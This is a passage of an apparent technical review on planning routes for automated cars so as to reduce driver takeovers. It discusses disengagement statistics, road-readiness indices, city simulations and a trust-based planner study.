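Many studies of takeovers rely on records from California. Since 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies testing automated cars to report when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The reports include the location and circumstances. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), test cars covered more than 9 million miles (over 14 million km) in the year to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*, from a group that campaigns for stricter rules, lists the results for three companies:

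| Company | Test distance (miles) | Disengagements | Distance per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 98,000 km |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 31,000 km |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 1,040 km |

If takeovers were spread evenly, the probability of a takeover on a 10 km road would be about 1% in a Nuro car and 0.01% in a Zoox car. But the DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They leave out private roads, other states and any system below Level 3. Companies also don't have to report disengagements on trips under a deployment permit, which covers service to the public rather than testing. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) adds that critics find the reporting inconsistent and the legal definition of a disengagement ambiguous.

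Even one company's figures can change quickly. Nuro's distance per disengagement fell by about two thirds in a year. New software, harder test roads or more cautious drivers could each explain the fall, but the totals alone do not show which did.

The safety drivers also differ from passengers in a Level 3 car. They are trained, watch the road throughout and may step in as a precaution, whereas a passenger who is reading will usually wait for a request to take over. Lee, Nguyen Long and Choi (2025) found in *Automated vehicles' safety* that the Californian disengagements reflect human perceptions, the environment and the testing organisation as well as technical failures.

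The test roads are also not typical, and engineers may pick them because they are difficult. *Operational Design Domain Feature Optimization Route Planning Tool* (Rodriguez Zarazua, Alrousan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that searches for routes with as much as possible of a chosen road feature. In five American cities, its routes always contained more of that feature than the shortest or fastest route did. Tests on such routes can give a good estimate of how often a car needs its driver at, say, roundabouts, but the average rate per kilometre would be misleading for a commuter.

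Statistical models fitted to these records have the same limits. *Prediction of Daily Disengagements of Automated Vehicles Using Explainable Machine Learning Approach* (2024) found that the day of the week and the distance driven contributed greatly to its predictions. Both may reflect testing schedules more than the difficulty of the roads. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) models disengagements by manufacturer and month, and warns that these totals hide differences between vehicles. Neither model gives a planner the probability of a disengagement on a particular road.

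California has decided to replace these reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says they included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies will instead report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and distance travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Data on hard braking could still help a planner find difficult places, but the data will no longer include precautionary takeovers, such as those before a bend, when no system has failed.

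### Thirty disengagements on one route

Seegert and colleagues made a more detailed record in Munich. Over four days in September 2025, their automated Volkswagen van drove 236 km in 26 rides on the same 9.9 km suburban route. It had 30 disengagements, or one every 7.9 km. An expert then reviewed the data from each one:

| Main cause | Disengagements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | The van lost track of an object |
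| Planning | 8 | A parked vehicle blocked the lane |
| Over-cautious safety driver | 6 | The van was driving safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | The software lost its connection to the vehicle |
| Localisation | 1 | The van's estimated position drifted by about 2 metres |

Parked vehicles give a route planner good reason to avoid a narrow street, but a lost hardware connection could happen almost anywhere. The six unnecessary interventions show where the driver felt uneasy, which may help predict voluntary takeovers but not requests from the system. The van requested none of the 30 takeovers, because it could not detect when it was beyond its limits.

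Disengagements were more common at low speed, often near traffic lights and stationary objects, so an average rate per kilometre would be wrong for most of the route. Estimating a separate rate for each place is also difficult. If a planner divides the route into 99 segments of 100 metres, at least 69 have no disengagements. The takeover probability in each of those could still be as high as about 11%, because at that probability there is a 5% chance of seeing no takeovers in 26 rides.

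Larger fleets would provide more data, but someone would have to sort it. *Automated Classification of ADS Disengagements Using Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that software can easily find disengagements in the logs, but people still classify the causes by hand. The paper tests eight neural networks for classifying them. *DRARL* (2025) automatically separates casual interventions from real failures of the driving software. It correctly identified 92.5% of 2,400 video frames as casual. Many frames can come from the same event, so this is not the share of takeovers it would classify correctly.

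### One takeover in 50 passes, or none in 10

Suppose a planner is choosing between two roads. Cars have driven the first 50 times with one takeover, and the second 10 times with none. The second road's observed takeover rate is lower, but it is based on far fewer drives.

| Estimate of takeover probability | 1 in 50 | 0 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 2.0% | 0% |
| Upper limit (95% confidence) | 9.1% | 26% |
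| Estimate with no prior information | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| Estimate using similar roads | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Using the observed rate of 0% as p would give the second road a weight of zero in the formula −ln(1 − p), as if a takeover there were impossible. The third row avoids this by treating all probabilities as equally plausible before the first drive. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary pass with a takeover and one without, so the estimates are 2/52 and 1/12.

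The last row assumes that similar roads have an average takeover rate of 3%, and gives this average as much weight as 20 passes. With k takeovers in n passes, the estimate is

(k + 20 × 0.03) / (n + 20).

As cars gather more data on a road, the estimate for that road depends less on the average for similar roads. The hierarchical models that GM Cruise's patent mentions can pool data in this way and estimate from the data how much weight to give the average.

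The method used to estimate takeovers can change which route is better. Suppose the second road is 300 metres longer and the passenger counts each takeover as 25 km of travel, as in an earlier example. Based on the observed rates, the second road avoids 0.02 takeovers, equivalent to 500 metres, so it is better. Based on the estimates from similar roads, it avoids only 0.003, equivalent to about 70 metres, so the first road is better.

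The upper limits matter to someone who wants to be confident that a road's risk is low. If a passenger insists on a takeover probability of at most 5%, neither road qualifies yet. Showing with 95% confidence that a road's takeover probability is below 1% takes about 300 passes without a takeover.

Errors can also add up along a route. If the model estimates a 1% chance of a takeover at each unprotected left turn when the true chance is 3%, a route with ten such turns has 0.3 expected takeovers instead of 0.1. Treating the ten errors as independent would make the route's total look more certain than it is.

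### Matching roads to the automation

Planners can use a map to predict some of the places where a car will need its driver, even if no one has tested the car there. For example, if a system works only on motorways, the takeover probability is 1 on every other road.

In *Capability-Based Routes for Development, Testing and Operation of Safe Automated Vehicles*, Lippert and Winner apply this idea to individual turns. They divide the road into small areas, usually parts of a lane, each with the same rules throughout. Each area has a speed limit and rules for crossing its boundaries, priority and overtaking. At one T-junction in Darmstadt, a car turning right must stop, then give way to motor vehicles and cyclists from two directions.

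These rules alone do not show how hard the turn is, so Lippert and Winner add details such as the speed of other traffic, the shape of the junction and anything that blocks the view. The car may enter an area only if it has passed tests for a set of capabilities that meets all of that area's requirements. The planner then searches for a route through permitted areas only. Lippert and Winner found such routes on a real road network, and the routes depended on which junctions a car could handle. They also list problems to solve before anyone can use the method in practice.

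Neidhardt (2025), in *Operational Design Domain*, presents a similar tool from the German Aerospace Center that combines OpenStreetMap with data from the city of Hamburg, checks the combined data against a car's operational design domain, and plans routes accordingly. A commercial product is already available for the first part of this task. HERE Technologies' *Define the operational design domain (ODD) to enable safe automated driving* (2024) advertises software that lets a carmaker select roads by their map attributes, restrict use by time and conditions, and approve the zones where drivers may switch on the automation.

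All of these tools give yes-or-no answers, so they can identify takeovers that are certain but can't distinguish an easy permitted road from a difficult one. A planner could set the takeover probability to 1 outside the operational design domain and use a learned estimate inside it. Other methods grade the roads themselves, such as the Leeds road readiness index, described in the next section.

### Predicting takeovers from bends

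Maps and records work well together when a measurable feature of the road explains much of the difficulty. For *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads*, López, Moll and colleagues (2026) drove an Audi Q2 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, both with Level 2 automation, on 159 km of rural roads near Valencia. They divided the roads into 33 segments and measured how much of each the cars could drive with the automation engaged. Each car drove in both directions, which gave 130 usable measurements.

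The best predictor was how much the road turns per kilometre, with left and right bends both counted as positive. On segments with less than 90 degrees of turning per kilometre, the model predicts that the automation will stay engaged for more than 90% of the distance. Above 360 degrees per kilometre, the predicted share falls below 25%, with a 95% range of 13% to 37%. On 8 km of such a road, the person would have to drive at least 6 km.

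The model explained 83% of the variation in the measurements. Predicting a new road is probably harder. López and colleagues divided the measurements at random for cross-validation, so the model could learn from one drive along a segment and then predict another drive along it. They also excluded disengagements they suspected were due to poor lane markings, but a real planner would have to include these.

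The result is a share of the distance, which helps estimate manual driving time but does not give the number of takeovers. On a 5 km segment, 90% engagement could mean one manual stretch of 500 metres or five of 100 metres.

López and colleagues consider roads with 90 to 225 degrees of turning per kilometre the most hazardous. On these roads the automation works for 60% to 90% of the distance, so drivers may come to trust it and be surprised when it disengages. Very winding roads may be safer in this respect, because people expect to drive. A planner that minimised only manual driving time would still choose a moderately winding road over a very winding one.

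### Weather, roadworks and other live data

Unlike bends, fog and roadworks change location. *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023), a report for Europe's national road authorities, proposes that the authorities share information about conditions beyond the range of a car's sensors. It examines bad weather, roadworks, traffic jams and tunnels. In each case, the car learns about a condition ahead and checks whether its automation can handle it. A Level 3 car can then request a takeover in good time or avoid the need for one. The road authority would supply information and guidance, but would not switch the automation on or off.

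To use such data, a planner has to combine the chance of a condition with its effect:

P(takeover) = P(fog) × P(takeover in fog) + P(no fog) × P(takeover without fog).

The commuter in the first section was certain to meet roadworks on the direct road and had a 50% chance of meeting fog. If the highway authority reports just before departure that the roadworks have finished, and roadside sensors detect no fog by the river, the chance of fog might drop to 10%, say. Expected takeovers on the direct road would then fall from 1.52 to 0.12. The 16 km motorway detour would mean about 190 km of extra driving per takeover avoided, instead of 11 km, and few commuters would choose it.

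Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, forecast such conditions while the car is moving. Their model tracks conditions such as visibility, traffic and the state of the car. At time t, it calculates

Pr(G at time t + k is outside the operational design domain | data up to t),

where G stands for all the monitored conditions and k is the number of time steps ahead. If this probability exceeds one threshold, the car warns the driver, and above a higher threshold it issues a critical warning. A similar forecast covers whether the driver is likely to be distracted or asleep. The three tested the method in a simulation.

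They suggest forecasting about 5 seconds ahead, in 10 half-second steps. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 150 metres in that time, so the warning usually comes too late to choose another road. Forecasting further ahead is difficult. In one simple version of the model, each condition changes by a random amount at every step. Suppose visibility is now 300 metres, the car needs 100 metres to drive itself, and a typical change is 2 metres per step. After 5 seconds, the typical total change is about 6 metres, and the risk of too little visibility is practically zero. After 20 minutes, the typical total change is 98 metres, and the risk is about 2%. That risk estimate depends heavily on the assumed size of each change, so a weather forecast would be a better basis for planning the route.

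### Can a model anticipate individual takeovers?

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict takeovers a few seconds ahead in everyday Level 2 driving. The test data included 162 hours of recordings from 150 drivers, with 1,793 takeovers. The models could use radar, vehicle data, route information, and video of the road and the driver.

When the models were also given the driver's pedal and steering inputs, the best one scored 0.514 for predicting a takeover within 3 seconds. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.120. But much of the best model's score came from recognising takeovers that had already begun. When the researchers removed the driver's inputs and ended the recordings at least a second before the driver acted, the best score was 0.070, compared with 0.035 for guessing. At one false alarm per hour, the models detected 28% of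 takeovers in the first test and at most 2% in the second.

Route planning may still be useful despite these results, because a planner needs to know how often people take over on a road, not exactly when, and an average can be accurate even if single events are unpredictable. But the results do show that a model's score may depend on information that is unavailable before the trip. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also uses such information, in this case how quickly the vehicle ahead seems to grow in the driver's view. It finds that the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second rise by about 20% for each small step beyond the rate at which drivers normally respond.

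Drivers initiated 92.5% of the takeovers in Wang and colleagues' data, so the records reflect drivers' habits as well as the limits of the automation. A winding road may also look safe because drivers never switch on the automation there, so no takeovers can occur. A planner should therefore divide the number of takeovers on a road by the number of times cars drove it with the automation on, not by all traffic.

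### Roads the planner stops using

A planner's route choices also affect what data it collects. Once it avoids a road, it collects no new data on whether the car could now handle that road. The delivery robot in the previous section, for example, would gather no new evidence about the crossings it had learned to avoid.

Suppose 100 roads each have a true takeover probability of 2%, and cars have driven each one 10 times. By chance, about 18 of the roads will have had at least one takeover, giving them observed rates of 10% or more. If the planner then avoids those roads, it will get no new data to correct the estimates. Estimates that are too low tend to be corrected, because cars keep using those roads until takeovers occur. Over time, the planner therefore overestimates the takeover probability on the roads it avoids and sends passengers on unnecessary detours.

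Pooling data from similar roads reduces this problem because one unlucky takeover then has less effect. Sharing records between cars also helps if some of the other cars have destinations on the avoided roads. Planners can also give old takeovers less weight, especially after a software update that might have fixed the cause.

Another solution is to send test cars down doubtful roads on purpose. An option in GM Cruise's patent inverts the edge weights so that a test car takes the route most likely to require a takeover. This gathers data on roads where the planner has the least, without experimenting on passengers' trips. But a safety driver's precautionary takeovers could keep a road's estimated risk too high, so engineers would have to remove those takeovers from the records before the planner used the data.

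## Simulations of how much longer the easier routes are

In a simulation of commuting in Leeds, cars that never needed a human driver travelled about a quarter further than ordinary cars. In a simulation of the Amsterdam region, automated cars travelled less than 1% further. The main difference between the simulations is that people in the Amsterdam model could drive wherever the automation did not work.

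### Leeds: trips without a human driver

*The effects of infrastructure quality on the usefulness of automated vehicles* (Tengilimoglu, Carsten and Wadud, 2024) simulated Level 4 cars in the north-west of the city. The map covered 405 km of mostly main roads, divided into 5,456 links averaging 74 metres. Nobody in the car could take over, so a trip was possible only if the car could drive all the way.

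The researchers scored each link from 0 to 1 on a road readiness index. Its 14 components include lane markings, lighting, speed limit, facilities for pedestrians and cyclists, and mobile phone coverage. The scoring took four months and relied mainly on satellite and street-view images. The weights came from a survey of 160 experts and hardly differ, ranging from 0.065 to 0.078, where equal weights would be 0.071.

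A much more important rule is that if any component scores zero, the whole link scores zero and the planner may not use it. For example, a link that scores 0.8 on everything except mobile coverage, where it scores zero, would have a weighted average of 0.74 but gets a final score of 0. In practice, the index mostly sorts roads into usable and unusable. No link in any of the simulations scored between 0.2 and 0.4, and at most 4% scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

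For the remaining links, the planner minimised a weighted sum of length and difficulty. Each link cost

α × (length / longest length) + (1 − α) × (1 − readiness),

with α set to 0.5. The trips came from the 2011 census, which recorded 27,187 car commuters between 1,715 pairs of zones in the area. The researchers simulated a basic car and a more capable one, first on the roads as they were and then with detailed digital maps everywhere and no roadworks:

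| Network | Car | Links unusable | Pairs of zones connected | Commuters served | Average extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detailed maps, some roadworks | Basic | 20% | 100 | 1,799 | 28% |
| No detailed maps, some roadworks | Capable | 18% | 120 | 2,018 | 27.2% |
| Detailed maps, no roadworks | Basic | 8% | 1,423 | 22,670 | 24.9% |
| Detailed maps, no roadworks | Capable | 5% | 1,498 | 23,847 | 22.6% |

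The four percentages describe different sets of trips. Without maps, the cars could complete only short trips of about 4 km, and the average detour was less than 1 km. With maps, the average trip was 7.7 km, including a detour of about 1.5 km. For some pairs of zones, the detour was as long as 8 km.

Tengilimoglu and colleagues conclude that digital infrastructure matters more than the car's capability. The table only partly supports this, because the second network has both better maps and no roadworks, and the simulations do not separate the two effects.

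### Why scattered difficult links block so many trips

Without maps, the basic car could not use a fifth of the links, but it failed to connect 94% of the pairs because one unusable link is enough to block a route. The average shortest route for a human driver was 7.1 km, or about 95 links. If each link independently had a 20% chance of being unusable, the chance that all 95 were usable would be less than one in a billion. Even at 5%, it would be only 0.8%. The capable car still connected 87% of pairs in that case, because it could go around many of the unusable links and because these links are often adjacent.

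A car can avoid an unusable link only if there is another suitable road nearby. In Leeds, the unusable links included many roundabouts and traffic islands with pedestrian crossings, which are common on main roads. Long tunnels near the university made almost half of the motorway links unusable for cars without detailed maps, but the tunnels made no motorway links unusable for cars that had them. Country roads in the north often lacked markings, lighting or mobile coverage, while streets in the business district scored surprisingly well because they separate pedestrians from traffic.

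The choice of starting points may have left more pairs of zones unconnected. Every trip from a zone began at the junction nearest its centre, so a few unusable links around that junction could cut the zone off from the other 43. Cutting off three zones would disconnect 13% of all pairs, which is about the share that the capable car could not connect even with maps.

A person could drive along a typical unusable link in about five seconds, so many passengers might accept one or two takeovers. The Leeds detours avoid every takeover, but they may still be worthwhile. If 5% of the links on the shortest routes are unusable, as in the network as a whole, a 6.3 km trip includes about four of them. A 1.4 km detour then adds about 350 metres per unusable link avoided, or 1.4 km per takeover avoided if all four links are next to each other and need only one takeover. The commuter in the first section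 would have had to travel nearly 11 km further for each takeover avoided.

### Where the extra distance comes from

A car in this simulation may take a longer route because a link is forbidden or because the planner prefers easier links. The published totals make it possible to roughly separate these two causes. For the capable car with maps, one trip between each connected pair totaled 6,813 to 7,527 miles (10,960 to 12,110 km), depending on α. The lowest total must be for α = 1, where only length counts. At α = 0.5, the average trip of 4.8 miles gives a total of about 7,190 miles, which is 5% to 6% more than the lowest total.

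The preference for easier links therefore added about 5.5% to the shortest permitted routes. Since the final routes were 22.6% longer than those of human drivers, avoiding the forbidden links must have added about 16%. This assumes that the 22.6% refers to total distance. If it is instead the average of each trip's percentage increase, short trips with relatively large detours may have raised it, in which case avoiding the forbidden links added less than 16%.

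Even the 5.5% is not purely the price of easier roads, because the formula charges the readiness penalty per link and not per kilometre. Suppose the longest link on the map is 2 km, and the planner compares two invented roads:

| Road | Length | Links | Readiness of each link | Cost at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Street | 1 km | 10 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Mill Lane | 1.5 km | 1 | 0.6 | 0.575 |

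The planner picks Mill Lane, although it is longer and harder, because the penalty applies ten times on High Street. For the capable car with maps, about 90% of the usable links scored above 0.8, so the number of links probably affected the choice of route more than their difficulty did. Multiplying the penalty by the link's length would stop the total from depending on how the map divides a road. A separate penalty for each difficult junction would still make sense.

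The simulation leaves out almost everything about junctions, including the time cars spend at them and some turn restrictions. It also assumes that cars always travel at the speed limit, regardless of traffic. The results therefore measure only extra distance, and travel time could increase by more or less than a quarter. The map also omits nearly all local streets, which tend to score worse than main roads, so even a trip that succeeds in the simulation might not reach the passenger's front door.

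The largest uncertainty is whether the index identifies the roads where cars really need help. The index rests on expert opinion, and the researchers did not compare it with observed takeovers. In López and colleagues' drives near Valencia, described in the previous section, bends were the best predictor of how much of a road the automation could handle, but curvature has less than 2% of the total weight in the Leeds index. The two results may both be right, since the Valencia cars had Level 2 systems and drove on country roads, but the contrast shows how much the choice of index could matter. Tengilimoglu and colleagues warn that their exact figures may be unreliable and will change as the technology improves, though they are more confident that automated cars will travel noticeably further.

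### Amsterdam: people drive where the car cannot

Madadi, Van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Road Networks for Automated Vehicles*, modelled a morning rush hour on 12,781 links in the Amsterdam region. Their program selected motorways, regional roads and main urban roads to upgrade for automated driving, and could reserve lanes or whole roads for automated cars. People drove themselves on all other roads.

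Drivers in the model choose routes by cost, with some random variation. An hour of manual driving costs €9 and an hour of automated driving 20% less, because people can do other things. The cost per kilometre also falls by at least 20%. At the same speed, an automated route could therefore be 25% longer than a manual one and cost no more. The actual increase in distance was tiny:

| Automated cars as a share of all cars | Their extra distance | Share of their distance automated | Share of their travel time automated |
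|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 70% | 42% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 73% | 43% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 73% | 45% |

One likely reason is that most people's best routes already used motorways and main roads. When half of all cars were automated, the automated cars covered 1.3% more distance on motorways than before and slightly less on urban roads.

Tengilimoglu and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with those from Amsterdam. Both studies find that automated cars travel further, but the increase in Leeds is more than 35 times as large. The Leeds cars had to avoid every difficult link, while the Amsterdam cars could use any road and were cheaper to travel in on some of them.

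With the small detours, the car drove over 70% of the distance, but people still spent more than half of their travel time driving because the upgraded roads were faster. For a passenger who wants to work, the share of time would be more useful than the share of distance.

The Amsterdam model accounts for congestion but adds no penalty for takeovers, and its results do not include how many occurred. Madadi and colleagues required the upgraded roads to form one connected network so that cars would not switch constantly between manual and automated driving, but a route could still enter and leave that network several times without penalty. Adding a penalty for each takeover would probably change some routes, but the model does not show whether they would become longer.

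### A longer route that is also faster

Sometimes the easier route costs no time at all. Reichenbach, Engel and colleagues, in *Automation-driven transformation of road infrastructure*, compared three routes for a commute of about 20 km from the German village of Graben-Neudorf to Karlsruhe. Their Level 4 car could drive itself on roads closed to cyclists and pedestrians, and could park itself at the destination. The commuter drove through ordinary city traffic. The researchers added half a minute to each trip for handing over control:

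| Route | Total time, ordinary car | Total time, Level 4 car | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector road (shortest) | 32 min | 28.5 min | 6 min |
| Arterial road | 31.5 min | 27.5 min | 7 min |
| Freeway (longest) | 30 min | 24 min | 10 min |

The freeway was the best route even for an ordinary car, so a planner that minimised travel time would choose it without considering automation. It also required the least manual driving, about 13.5 minutes compared with 22 on the collector road.

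The times for the Level 4 car depend on optimistic assumptions. Of the 6 minutes it saved on the freeway, 4 came from smoother traffic on the open road and 2 from not having to look for parking. The collector road would also need a ban on cyclists along one stretch and some new barriers before the car could drive itself there. The freeway's advantage for ordinary cars doesn't depend on these assumptions, but it does depend on traffic, which the researchers set at 70% of the road's capacity. A jam on the freeway could bring back the trade-off between travel time and manual driving.

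### Limits on turns and on remote help

Newer research also considers fleets, whose operators can choose which roads to serve. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) presents a method that selects roads for a robotaxi service and plans all its trips together, and applies it to Manhattan. The operator can limit the number of left turns in each trip, as a rough measure of risk. This method could allow two difficult turns in a trip and reject a third, whereas the Leeds planner forbids difficult links completely.

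The limit applies to each trip separately, so the algorithm must track the turns made so far. Li and Zardini examined how such limits affect the operator's profit and the area it can serve. Left turns are easy to count on a map, but the count doesn't distinguish a turn with its own traffic light from one across fast oncoming traffic.

If remote operators drive the cars where the automation cannot, the number of operators may also affect the routes. *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares the cost of a fleet's routes with unlimited remote operators to the cost with only a few. With few operators, a car may have to avoid an otherwise acceptable direct road because all of them are busy. Unlike a difficult junction, a shortage of free operators can end within minutes.

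### Many handovers in one place

When many planners prefer the same easy road, their cars may all have to hand over control where it ends. Vreeswijk, Wijbenga and Schindler (2020), in *Cooperative Automated Driving for managing Transition Areas and the Operational Design Domain*, call such places transition areas. Their project, TransAID, developed three ways to reduce the disturbance to traffic:

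- Prevent the handover, for example by giving cars the information they need to continue.
- Support it, by telling surrounding vehicles to make room or showing a car where it can stop safely.
- Spread handovers along the road, so that the cars do not all change control at the same point.

Suppose 600 automated cars an hour approach the end of an automated road at 30 metres per second, and each handover takes 10 seconds. On average, 1.7 cars are changing control at any moment. If all the handovers take place within 300 metres, there is one such car for every 180 metres of road. If they are spread over 3 km, there is one for every 1.8 km, but people must drive for longer, by at most 90 seconds in the cars that hand over first.

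A route planner could also spread the handovers by sending cars to different exits, though this would make some trips longer. If automated cars had reserved lanes, handovers may still cluster where the lanes begin and end. Vreeswijk and colleagues assume that clustered handovers harm safety and traffic flow, but do not measure by how much.

### One takeover that leads to others

Takeovers may also spread from car to car. A driver who takes over may brake or leave a larger gap, and the driver behind may respond by taking over too. Li, Pu and colleagues (2025) modeled this process mathematically in *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic*. In their model, each partly automated car switches between manual and automated control at a rate that depends on which of the two the car ahead is using. Each switch takes 3 seconds.

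Takeovers reduce the capacity of the road because people in the model keep a larger distance than the automation does. The average time between two cars passing the same point is

time gap + standstill distance / speed.

The time gap is 1.0 second and the standstill distance 5 metres in automated mode, compared with 1.5 seconds and 7 metres in manual mode. At 10 metres per second, a fully automated lane therefore carries 2,400 cars an hour and a fully manual one 1,636.

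If a manual car ahead makes a takeover more likely, each takeover raises the chance of another behind it. Most cars then end up in manual mode, and the road carries fewer cars than when drivers ignore the car ahead. With recorded speeds from American highways, the largest difference in capacity was about 100 cars an hour per lane. Automated cars can also encourage drivers behind them to switch the automation on, but the resulting gain in capacity was smaller. The disturbances shrank as the share of cars without automation rose, because fewer cars could switch.

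The result depends on switching rates that Li and colleagues chose for comparison rather than measured. In their congested scenario without cascades, an automated car begins to switch to manual after 2 seconds on average, and a manual car begins to switch back after 10. Each switch takes 3 seconds, so a full cycle averages 18 seconds and people take over more than three times a minute. In the everyday Level 2 recordings that Wang and colleagues used to test their predictions, drivers took over about once every five and a half minutes. Cascades may still occur at realistic rates, but the figure of 100 cars an hour is not a forecast.

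The model also replaces the actual car ahead with an average over all traffic, so it can show that takeovers may reinforce each other but not where on a road this would begin. The main lesson for route planning is that a road's takeover probability may rise or fall with the number of automated cars on it. A planner that sends a whole fleet to the easiest road may therefore change the probability it relied on. Estimating this effect would require takeover records that include how the car ahead was behaving and, if possible, whether a person was driving it.

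## User studies of route planners built around the passenger

Passengers sometimes take over because they do not trust the car, even though it could have continued safely. A planner can try to prevent this by choosing roads where people are more willing to leave the car in control. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, by Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, describes such a planner and a user study of its routes in a driving simulator.

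### Trust as a hidden quantity

The planner works on a small invented map. Each road segment has at most one incident: a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. The planner knows what lies on the next segment but cannot observe the passenger's trust, so it uses a partially observable decision process, as the Boston planner did for tiredness. Trust ranges from 1 to 7, and after each incident it changes according to the rule

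new trust = α × old trust + β + random error.

The values of α and β depend on the type of incident and on whether the person took over. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 1.2, a trust of 4 rises to 4.4 on average, while a trust of 6 stays the same.

Trust affects takeovers through a belief b, which is the person's own estimate of the chance that the car will handle the incident. The probability that the person leaves the car in control is

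1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b × (reward for success) + (1 − b) × (reward for failure).

Sheng and colleagues chose the rewards themselves:

| Incident | Car succeeds | Car fails | Person drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 3 | −9 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Oncoming truck | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the passenger is 90% sure that the car will stop for a pedestrian, x is 1.8 and the chance of a takeover is 14%. The chance rises to 50% if the passenger is 75% sure, and to 86% if the passenger is 60% sure.

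The planner also uses these rewards to choose the route with the highest expected total. Successes score more when the manoeuvre is harder, and an empty segment scores 5. Manual driving scores zero because the researchers wanted to leave people free to read or use their phones. Oddly, the planner scores meeting a pedestrian higher than meeting a truck. A pedestrian is worth 1.5 points on average even if the passenger has a 50% chance of taking over, while a truck is worth at most 0.73.

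To fit the model, the researchers showed videos of simulated drives to 100 online participants. As the car approached an incident, each participant decided whether to take over. They then watched either the car or a person handle it, and answered four questions about their trust. Each participant saw nine incidents, three of each type. Trust was more likely to rise when participants left the car in control, and tended to stay level or fall when they took over.

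A model that included trust fitted these decisions better than one that did not, with a log-likelihood (a measure of fit) of −359.37 compared with −446.83. If these totals cover all 900 decisions, including trust raised the typical probability that the model assigned to a person's actual choice from about 61% to 67%. Some of this improvement may come from lasting differences between people, because someone who dislikes automation will report low trust and take over often throughout. That part of the improvement would not support the planner's more specific assumption that a good experience early in a trip makes a later takeover less likely.

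For ethical reasons, the videos contained no crashes or near-crashes, so the data cannot show how far trust falls after the car makes a mistake.

### Two routes with the same incidents

The researchers then computed one route with the trust model and another with a model in which takeovers depend only on the type of incident:

| Segment | Trust-based route | Trust-free route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oncoming truck | Pedestrian |
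| 2 | Empty | Empty |
| 3 | Obstacle | Obstacle |
| 4 | Pedestrian | Oncoming truck |

Twenty-two people from a university community, with an average age of 24, rode in a moving simulator, 11 on each of the two routes. Before every incident, the car sounded an alarm and displayed what was ahead. Participants could take over at any time but had to switch the automation back on after the incident.

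Participants on the trust-based route took over less often and had higher total rewards. The difference in rewards was statistically significant (F(1, 20) = 9.14), with the route accounting for about 31% of the variation. They were also more confident that the car would arrive safely, found the route easier and had fewer concerns about it. Both groups were roughly neutral on whether their route was dangerous. The researchers report no significance test for the survey answers.

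On the trust-based route, trust rose after the truck and on the empty segment, then fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian. On the other route, it dropped sharply at the pedestrian and recovered slowly. Starting with an easy incident may therefore help, but with 11 people per route, the study was too small to show how much.

The comparison is less informative about route planning. In the trust-free model, an incident has the same chance of causing a takeover wherever it occurs, so both routes have the same expected reward and a trust-free planner could have picked either. The experiment therefore compared the same incidents in two different orders, and a commuter who returns by the same road meets them in reverse order.

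The reward also measures almost the same thing as the number of takeovers. Because the car never failed, anyone who left it in control throughout scored 11 points. Taking over for the pedestrian lowered the score by 3 points, and taking over for the obstacle lowered it by 2. Nobody took over for the truck, a result the takeover formula does not predict well. Even for a passenger who trusts the car completely, the formula gives a 27% chance of a takeover at the truck. At that rate, the chance that none of 22 people would take over is about 1 in 1,000.

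Fewer takeovers show that people relied on the car more, which is safe only if the car is reliable enough. The reward table sets a very low standard for reliability. If the car fails to handle a pedestrian with probability f, leaving it in control is worth 3(1 − f) − 9f points, which exceeds the zero for manual driving when f is below 25%. A planner with these rewards would favour automation even if the car hit one pedestrian in five. Raising the penalty from 9 to 3,000 would lower the limit to about 1 in 1,000. But the takeover formula uses the same numbers and would then predict that almost everyone takes over. The planner would therefore need separate values for safety and for people's behaviour.

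Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that too much trust can be fatal, and cite crashes of Teslas on Autopilot. It would be safer to aim for trust that matches the car's reliability at each place. The planner could then avoid junctions where people take over needlessly, without trying to relax passengers at junctions where the car often needs help.

### Trust against distance and energy

The rewards in this experiment did not include distance. In a later analysis, the researchers weighed distance and energy use against the passenger's trust, either averaged over the trip or on arrival. They varied the weights in steps of 0.01 and computed the best policy for each combination. For distance and trust on arrival, they name three of the results:

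| Weight on distance | Weight on trust | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A–C–E–I–K (shortest) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A–B–E–I–K |
| 0 | 1 | A–D–F–H–K (highest trust on arrival) |

What equal weights mean depends on the unit of distance. The map uses units of 10 miles, so equal weights make one point of trust worth a 16 km detour. If the map used kilometres, the same weights would make it worth a detour of only 1 km. Few passengers could say which of these trade-offs they prefer.

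The energy results depend on the assumption that manual driving uses 25% more energy than automated driving. Under that assumption, each takeover increases energy use, so the goals of saving energy and avoiding takeovers partly overlap. They would overlap less in a car whose automation saved less energy.

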